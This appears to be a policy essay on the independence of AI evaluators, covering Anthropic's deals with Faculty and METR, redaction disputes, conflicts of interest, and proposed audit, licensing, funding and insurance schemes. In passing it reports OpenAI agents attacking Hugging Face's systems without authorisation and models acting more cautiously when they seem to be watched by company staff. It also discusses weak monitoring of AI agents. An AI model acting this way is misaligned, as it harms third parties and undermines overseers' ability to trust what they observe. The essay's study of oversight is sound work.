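An evaluator's independence from a developer depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who controls its access and who controls what it publishes. Choice alone can bias a report, even if the developer pays the evaluator nothing. Suppose that five evaluators are equally honest and skilled but differ in severity. If the developer knows which is the most lenient and picks it, the reports will be too favourable by 1.16 standard deviations on average, the same bias as when a bond issuer publishes the best of five ratings.

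### Accenture's two roles

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would put evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) and test the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

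Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, the company said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it has set 15 December as the target date for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

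Accenture also sells services built on the product it evaluates. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Pooled funding wouldn't remove this conflict. Suppose Accenture earns $500 million a year from projects built on Claude, and a damaging report would put off one customer in ten. The report would cost Accenture $50 million a year in revenue, no matter who paid for it. A heavy user has a reason to learn about Claude's faults, but it can do so privately, without losing the customers that a published report would put off.

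Accenture's size is somewhat reassuring. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in five equal yearly payments, each would be $200 million, or about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. By DeAngelo's argument, a firm that large should have more to lose from a scandal than from losing one client. But Faculty will do the evaluating, and its managers may depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture does, just as the partner in charge of Enron's audit depended on Enron more than his firm did.

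In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its criteria for evaluators, which includes holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that Anthropic pays directly can meet this criterion only if "dependent" means something like "unable to survive without the money", a standard that most auditors of public companies would also meet.

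### METR's donations and free model use

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. But it does accept a large amount of free use of AI models, which it needs for its tests and its own engineering.

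In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes, six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do.

| | Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free model use |
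| Who controls access | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who controls publication | Anthropic can approve reports by firms that are new to it | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |

METR's funding completely changes the answer to only one of the four questions. Its staff still can't assess Anthropic's models from inside the company unless Anthropic agrees.

### Other private evaluators

Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

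Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It also sells products. That income could make it less dependent on any one developer, or it could make it more dependent if the developers it tests also buy those products.

OpenAI announced embedded assessors of its own in November 2026, after saying in September that it would let outside groups test models during training. Testing at that stage can reveal faults that may be hidden in the finished model, but it also exposes more of what the company wants to keep from its rivals.

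### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it may still need the developer's permission to test its models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A public body that relies on voluntary access has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers.

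Public funding moves control of an evaluator's budget from the developer to politicians, who have interests too. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House may dislike a bad report on an American company if it wants American companies to stay ahead, or may welcome a bad report if it is quarrelling with that company.

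### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its document of 22 September also mentioned the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). This left room for disputes over what assessors could publish.

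Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The story, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October. One of the two sources added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

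The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would limit leaks, but an evaluator who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with and depends more on that company for work.

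*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

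Anthropic's reply concedes a good deal, because the right to approve a report lets Anthropic block it, and a new evaluator has the least reputation to rely on if it objects. Accenture had no public record of evaluating Anthropic's models before September, so this right presumably covers its early reports. Newcomers may well make more mistakes, as Anthropic says, but it could correct those by commenting on a draft instead.

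Stan and Radar Digital give contradictory summaries of the contracts that Reuters saw. Stan writes that one contract said developers already let evaluators publish confidential details without consent, while Radar Digital writes that some contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's version fits better with the terms that METR has published.

The sources may have been evaluators who would benefit from better terms. But neither company denied wanting some control, and their replies describe much of what the sources had complained about.

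### Why trade secrets are hard to separate from risks

The fear of leaks is at least partly justified. An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves, and METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

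AI developers find it harder than drug companies do to keep a recipe secret without hiding whether the product is safe. Rivals would like to know how much computing power went into a model, how quickly the next one is improving and how much research AI now does. These facts are also among the best evidence of how soon a model might become dangerous. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

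Both companies were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible share sales, as BNN Bloomberg notes. If a bad report took 0.1% off the value of a $1 trillion company, its owners would lose $1 billion, as much as Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture over five years. Any developer therefore has a strong motive to classify an embarrassing fact as a trade secret.

### What readers lose to redactions

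METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

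Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

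The terms Anthropic described in October seem narrower. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only within categories agreed in advance, though EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. The assessment had begun two months earlier, which may explain the broader right. Having a neutral person rule on disputed redactions would be an improvement, and that person would need to see only the disputed passages.

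Suppose an evaluator has six pieces of evidence that point to a low risk and four that point to a high one, and the developer removes the four because they concern training methods. Readers who see only the other six will be far too confident that the risk is low. METR's right to describe what is missing guards against this, but readers still can't see the missing evidence. When a developer redacts heavily, outsiders have to trust the evaluator's opinion because they can't check the evidence behind it, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

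Even so, readers learned something they wouldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

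### Depending on future access

An evaluator that takes no fees can still have a quasi-rent to protect, which is its access next year. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot exercise behind the report. One result was that participating companies had a "silent exit" option.

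A company that can leave without publicity can seek a favourable report by withdrawing from an unfavourable one. If five equally safe companies take part and the one with the worst result drops out, the average for the other four will look 0.29 standard deviations better than it should, even if METR reports each result exactly as it found it. METR had a sensible reason to offer this option, because companies might otherwise have refused to join the pilot.

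METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It had already removed some colourful details that supported its claims, and it used its own judgement to decide which removals readers needed to know about. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has to make dozens of such judgements and can easily deceive itself when making them.

An investigation at OpenAI raises the same worry. In August METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand logs. Radar Digital reports that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented, and that they said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions except the cuts they identified. The changes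 may all have been improvements, but a company's corrections tend to favour it even when they are fair.

Gyges thinks these ties disqualify METR. He argues that it isn't meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The last point is correct, and METR's donations don't change that. METR conceded in 2025 that its review practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them, and that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

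A developer has less power to revoke an evaluator's access when the public would notice. Anthropic has publicly promised to admit METR, so expelling it after a harsh report would be news, much as investors notice when a company dismisses its auditor. But Anthropic could still reply more slowly to METR's next request for data without attracting attention.

### Jobs, friends and former employers

In November 2026 METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Suppose such a job would pay $500,000 a year more than the evaluator earns now and last four years. A harsh report that lowers the chance of an offer by ten percentage points would then cost the evaluator $200,000 in expected pay, even though Anthropic has never paid METR anything.

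The effect could also go the other way, because a company that hires people to find faults in its models wants people who are good at it, and a sharp report is good evidence of that skill. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the people hiring value skill more than friendliness, and an applicant can't be sure. METR's disclosure lets readers discount the report, but, as with the disclosures in the coin-jar experiment, they can't tell by how much. Taking the evaluator off the assessment as soon as hiring talks begin would work better. In a small field, however, this would remove some of the people best able to judge the model, since they are also the people its developer most wants to hire.

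People also move from developers to evaluators, which creates different ties. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, used to work at OpenAI. A former employee knows where to look and which answers to doubt, but may also want to protect old friends, hold a grudge or still own shares in the company.

Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR has worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who takes both facts from METR's own disclosure and praises its candour, argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic. If he is right, many of the other people qualified to do the work would have to withdraw too. METR answers that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, and that independent funding helps to keep its research accurate.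 This is a reasonable answer to concerns about money, but disclosure is a weaker remedy for conflicts that arise from friendship, as Justice Scalia's duck hunt showed.

### Donors with stakes in AI

METR bars donations from employees of leading AI companies, but not from all investors in them. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led.

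A donor who still held $100 million of Anthropic's shares would lose $100,000 if a harsh METR report lowered their price by 0.1%. That is a small sum for someone so rich, and no evidence suggests that either man has tried to influence METR's findings. But a donor can influence an evaluator without trying if its staff know what he owns.

Many of the same donors give because they think advanced AI is dangerous, so a nonprofit that depends on them may have more to lose from a reassuring report than from an alarming one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. Critics therefore accuse METR of being too close both to Anthropic and to people who fear what Anthropic builds. The two pressures could combine rather than cancel out, producing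 reports that are harsh about AI in general but gentle with the company that shares the donors' worries.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Funding can also compromise a test even if nobody has rigged it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, then revealed that OpenAI had paid for it.

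Some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and the arrangement drew heavy criticism in January 2025. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing that role until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch apologised for not having been more open with its contributors.

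In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's own result isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI may have given the version it tested more computing time, the released model was different, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

A small leak of answers can distort such a test. If a model can solve 10% of the problems, knowing the answers to one in six of the others would raise its score to 25%. To address this, Epoch held back some problems that OpenAI had never seen. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has than on equally hard ones the developer hasn't seen, it has probably learned from the answers. This check is more useful than a promise not to use the answers because it works regardless of who pays for the test.

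### METR's criticism of Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced that METR's team had moved in, METR published a critical review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. METR called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

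The review is good evidence against the simplest worry, that an evaluator inside a company won't dare to criticise it. It also shows that Anthropic either couldn't stop such a review or chose not to. It doesn't show whether METR would have been even harsher if it had needed nothing from Anthropic.

METR's best guess was that the risk really was low, though mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In both cases METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and accepted its main conclusion. That may be the right answer, but it is also roughly what one would expect from an honest evaluator that leans slightly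 towards its host, because a finding that the risk was not low would have been the most damaging to Anthropic.

How much a critical report should reassure anyone depends on how many reports there are. Suppose an independent evaluator would criticise half of the reports it reviews and a dependent one only a fifth, and that both kinds of evaluator are equally likely at the start. One critical review raises the chance that the evaluator is independent to

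0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71%.

But if that is the only critical review out of five, the chance is just 28%. METR has written more than one critical review. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Nobody knows how many of METR's reviews should have been critical.

METR's record is also weak evidence about evaluators who work under other terms. METR takes no fees, controls most of what it publishes, and is well enough known that silencing it would be embarrassing. A new firm that Anthropic pays, and whose reports Anthropic has the right to approve, has none of these protections. In another encouraging case, Apollo Research advised in 2025 against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. But Anthropic didn't release that version, so publishing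 the criticism did the company relatively little harm.

### Measuring the bias

Nobody appears to have measured how much payment by developers biases evaluations of AI models. AI evaluation has no counterpart to the back-checks in Gujarat or to the hundreds of trials behind the comparisons of drug research. The reasons to expect a bias are the evidence from those other fields and the obvious incentives.

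There are too few evaluations for a comparison of paid and unpaid ones to settle much yet. A study would need around 145 evaluations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a bias of a third of a standard deviation, which is about what Moore and colleagues found among auditors. With ten in each group, it could reliably detect only a bias of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the one found among forensic psychologists. Developers also choose which models go to which evaluators, so a difference between the groups might have nothing to do with payment.

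An experiment like the one on forensic psychologists would be more practical. Researchers could give about a hundred qualified testers the same records of a model's behaviour, tell half of them that the developer had commissioned the assessment and the other half that a regulator had, and compare their ratings. The testers wouldn't need access to any company's secrets. The experiment couldn't measure the effects of fearing to lose access or hoping for a job, but it would give the first direct estimate of how much AI evaluators favour whoever hired them.

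## Rules proposed to make AI evaluators independent

Companies, evaluators and legislators are writing rules to limit bias in AI evaluations before anyone has measured it. Most of the proposed rules would remove only one or two of a developer's powers over its evaluator.

### The White House accord and the EU code

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, and both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are to check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors is to receive all the reports.

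Reporting to independent directors gives an evaluator some protection, because the managers who built the safeguards can't hide the report. But Lennox studied audit committees, which had a similar job, and found that their independent members were more likely to leave after objecting to a change of auditor.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In early December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

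Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the passages quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) support her objection. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, agree with it on a short list of things to check, and still keep its promise. The accord makes outside assessment more likely without reducing the developer's power over the assessor.

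The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The version published in July 2025 commits signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test models that could cause very large harms. A signatory is exempt if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

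Since the developer appoints the evaluator, it can still choose a lenient one. The exception for failed searches also gives the developer a reason not to search very hard.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks evaluators to disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators that includes METR, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation in its standard, AEF-1. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need to be able to ask the model any question and, ideally, to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

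These conditions limit the sponsor's power to make a test easy to pass. If a tester has a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious fault on each day of work, a three-day test will find it 27% of the time and a thirty-day test 96% of the time. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have reportedly demanded very quick evaluations.

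AEF-1 is less strict about ties between evaluators and developers. It rules out "organizational or financial control" of the evaluator by the developer. It also tells evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, with specific questions about, for example, shareholdings and whether any staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these questions miss many of the ties that matter. The table lists the gaps he identifies alongside stricter rules. The first two rules come from a scientific journal and from American heart associations, and the others are possible remedies.

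| Tie | Treatment in AEF-1 | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consulting work at the developer | No specific question | Disclose anything in the past 48 months |
| Control of the evaluator by a competitor | Disclose shareholdings | Take part in discussion, but not in the decision |
| Talks about a future job | No specific question | Leave the assessment when talks begin |
| Donors' investments in AI companies | No disclosure required | Publish each large donor's holdings |
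| Hope of future access | Not addressed | Let someone else decide who returns |

A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI and other companies, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. A researcher advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI credited the researcher as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. The researcher later co-wrote an evaluation of that model for Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory.

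The example about competitors is harder to judge. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Funding from a rival would normally push an evaluator to be harsher. But if two developers each controlled the other's evaluator, both might prefer lenient reports.

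People involved in the Forum's work had responded to an earlier post by Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. The standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably already covers job talks and past employers, though its checklist has no specific question about them. METR's conduct offers some support for this reading, since it accurately answered "No" to the question about current employment but elsewhere disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. A less scrupulous evaluator could have stopped at "No", so Bak-Coleman is right to want a specific question on the checklist, and adding one would take almost no effort.

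Disclosure wouldn't remove the influence of hoping for future access, because readers already know that evaluators want to be invited back. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that people who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them those resources, even if the company never threatens them. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control and a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that test, METR controls its donations but only part of its computing supply.

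### Conditions for working inside a company

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei offered to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, the Forum published a letter setting out its terms. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors. It also calls for them to be able to go directly to the board, publish their results and criticise the company without retaliation.

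The letter also asks each company to admit evaluators with different specialities and points of view. This would limit the bias if the company chooses them. If it must admit three of five equally skilled evaluators and picks the three most lenient, their average assessment is too favourable by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for the most lenient one alone. The strictest of the three is right on average.

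Protecting evaluators from retaliation is harder, because a developer can decline to renew their access and blame its budget. Guaranteeing access for three years would only partly help. If losing access would cost an evaluator $10 million now, the same loss in three years would be equivalent to losing about $7.5 million today, at a discount rate of 10%. The evaluator would therefore still have about three-quarters of its original financial incentive to be lenient. The guarantee would work much better if someone other than the developer decided whether to renew access.

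Some experienced auditors object to evaluators working inside the company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that evaluators who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

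Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to see how evaluators could get that access without risking friendships with staff that would weaken their independence. Replacing the team every year or two would limit the friendships but also lose much of what the team had learned. Interviewing staff without sharing their office might be a better compromise, though the evaluators would miss whatever nobody thought to mention.

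Amodei said Anthropic couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The letter's demand for freedom to publish doesn't settle who decides whether a disputed sentence contains a secret.

Employee-like access could affect the model's behaviour. In August, Transluce reported that leading models acted somewhat differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An embedded evaluator working through an employee's account might therefore see more cautious behaviour than the public does. The effects were small on average, and the evaluator could check for them by repeating some tests from an ordinary account.

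### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would examine the models a developer sells, its private use of its own models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with outside standards. The auditor would decide how to measure safety, which would make it harder for the company to design a test that it will pass.

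The paper's safeguards for independence address several of the gaps in AEF-1. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor.

A waiting period weakens the incentive created by a future job only gradually. In the earlier example of an evaluator hoping for a four-year job at the developer, a harsh report had an expected cost of $200,000. If a one-year wait uses up the first of those four years, the expected cost falls to $150,000, and a two-year wait reduces it to $100,000. Longer waits would reduce it further, but some of the best candidates might then refuse to become auditors.

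Brundage and colleagues also want each report to state how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four assurance levels. They recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors get more private information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

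Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's safety claim is true, and that an auditor never rejects a true claim. If a level 1 audit catches a false claim 30% of the time, a clean report raises the chance that the claim is true to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%.

If a level 2 audit catches 60% of false claims and passes every true one, a clean report raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 71%. Readers who see only the word "audited" can't tell a level 1 audit from a level 2 audit, so a company with something to hide will choose the weaker one. If reports state the level, readers can ask why a company stopped at level 1 when its rivals accepted level 2, much as car buyers become suspicious of a seller who doesn't show a certificate.

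The paper is more cautious about payment. It says that alternatives that make auditors less dependent on their clients "should also be urgently explored", but none of its eight recommended next steps would change who pays. One of them is a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would then have more to lose by giving in to a client, but they would still have an incentive to do so. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could become auditors, although not every contributor endorses every claim.

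### Licensed verifiers and the laws that create them

Under other proposals, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers that meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

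Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with a law on AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AI Frontiers, which reported that the bill had failed, describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits and had the state attorney general accredit the certifiers. Under the signed law, another state agency designates independent verification organizations (IVOs) that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to use one.

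The table gives the position of the main American measures in late 2026, using details from Kalkar and colleagues and AI Frontiers.

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in the House in July | Commerce Department | The largest must have an IVO assess them every six months |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September | Government Operations Agency | None has to use an IVO |
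| Connecticut pilot | Passed in May | Consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | Certification would help a company in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July | Auditors must be qualified professionals | The largest need a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

The FRONTIER Act follows the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Under the proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, according to AI Frontiers. Licensing excludes incompetent evaluators and perhaps those with obvious ties to developers, but a company in Connecticut could still look for the most lenient of the five evaluators.

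California's second law, AB 1405, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. This objection concerns cost and duplication rather than conflicts of interest, which could also arise under a single national register.

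Requiring audits also does little good if they cover too little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but research cited in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed assessment system may protect AI companies more than people.

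### Whether competition would make verifiers stricter

Supporters of IVOs point to the speed of AI development. Legislators and regulators understand the newest models less well than the companies that build them, and a rule that requires a particular test may be useless a year later. Private verifiers could hire specialists and change their methods quickly. If they compete, each has a reason to find better and cheaper tests.

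This is a strong argument for letting verifiers design the tests, but a much weaker one for letting developers choose the verifier, because a developer that wants a certificate may prefer a lenient verifier to a clever one. Competition among rating agencies, and among garages that test vehicle emissions, sometimes favored the lenient ones.

Supporters can reply that an IVO would lose its licence if the government caught it being lenient. DeAngelo's argument about size implies that this threat works best on an IVO with many clients, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Suppose each client is worth $20 million in future profit, and an IVO can expect to lose $10 million in business by issuing an honest but damaging report. An IVO with four clients would lose $80 million with its licence, so the chance of being caught would have to be 12.5% to offset the gain from softening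 the report. With a hundred clients, a 0.5% chance would be enough.

The government could catch more of the lenient independent verification organizations (IVOs) by choosing and paying a second IVO to repeat a random share of the assessments. Gujarat used similar back-checks for pollution audits, but two honest experts will disagree more often about an AI model than about the amount of dust in a chimney's emissions. The government could also assign IVOs to assessments itself and give more work to the most accurate ones, so that they would still compete on methods.

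Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding should apply only to the version and use of a system that the IVO examined. Otherwise a company could get a cautious version certified and then use the certificate to advertise a different version, much as Meta did with its leaderboard ranking.

### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly. Leading AI companies would instead contribute to a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie cite 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report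 interference.

The assessors would still need each developer's cooperation for access, and their staff might hope to work there later. The fund would also need to be large, because if developers kept paying evaluators directly for most of the work, the fund's assessors could become a small and poorly informed minority. Anthropic's planned investment in its work with Accenture, about $200 million a year, is four times the largest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's estimate.

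Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, should bring the first members together and provide the initial money. This would be the quickest start, but the Forum's members don't all want the same kind of scrutiny. In its report on outside assessments, the Forum supports them "where appropriate" and leaves developers to decide when to involve assessors and how deeply. The report also describes work that only checks whether a developer ran its own tests properly. An assessor limited to that work can't correct a test that was too easy.

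Companies can also leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report. If five companies each contribute $20 million, the fund's managers risk losing a fifth of their budget whenever they appoint a strict assessor. Contributions would therefore have to be compulsory, and the managers independent of the companies that pay, as with a pool for factory audits.

### Insurance in place of certificates

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose money if it understated the risk. If a developer needs $1 billion of cover and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year, the insurer should expect to pay out an average of $20 million a year. If it understates the chance as 1% and charges $10 million, it will lose an average of $10 million a year. A certifier that understates the risk loses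 nothing unless someone exposes it and can make it pay.

Compulsory insurance would also give the insurer some control over how much access it gets. A developer can refuse METR's request for records and keep operating, but if it needed insurance to operate, it would have to satisfy some insurer. A rival insurer might ask fewer questions, but it would then be risking its own money on a model it hadn't examined.

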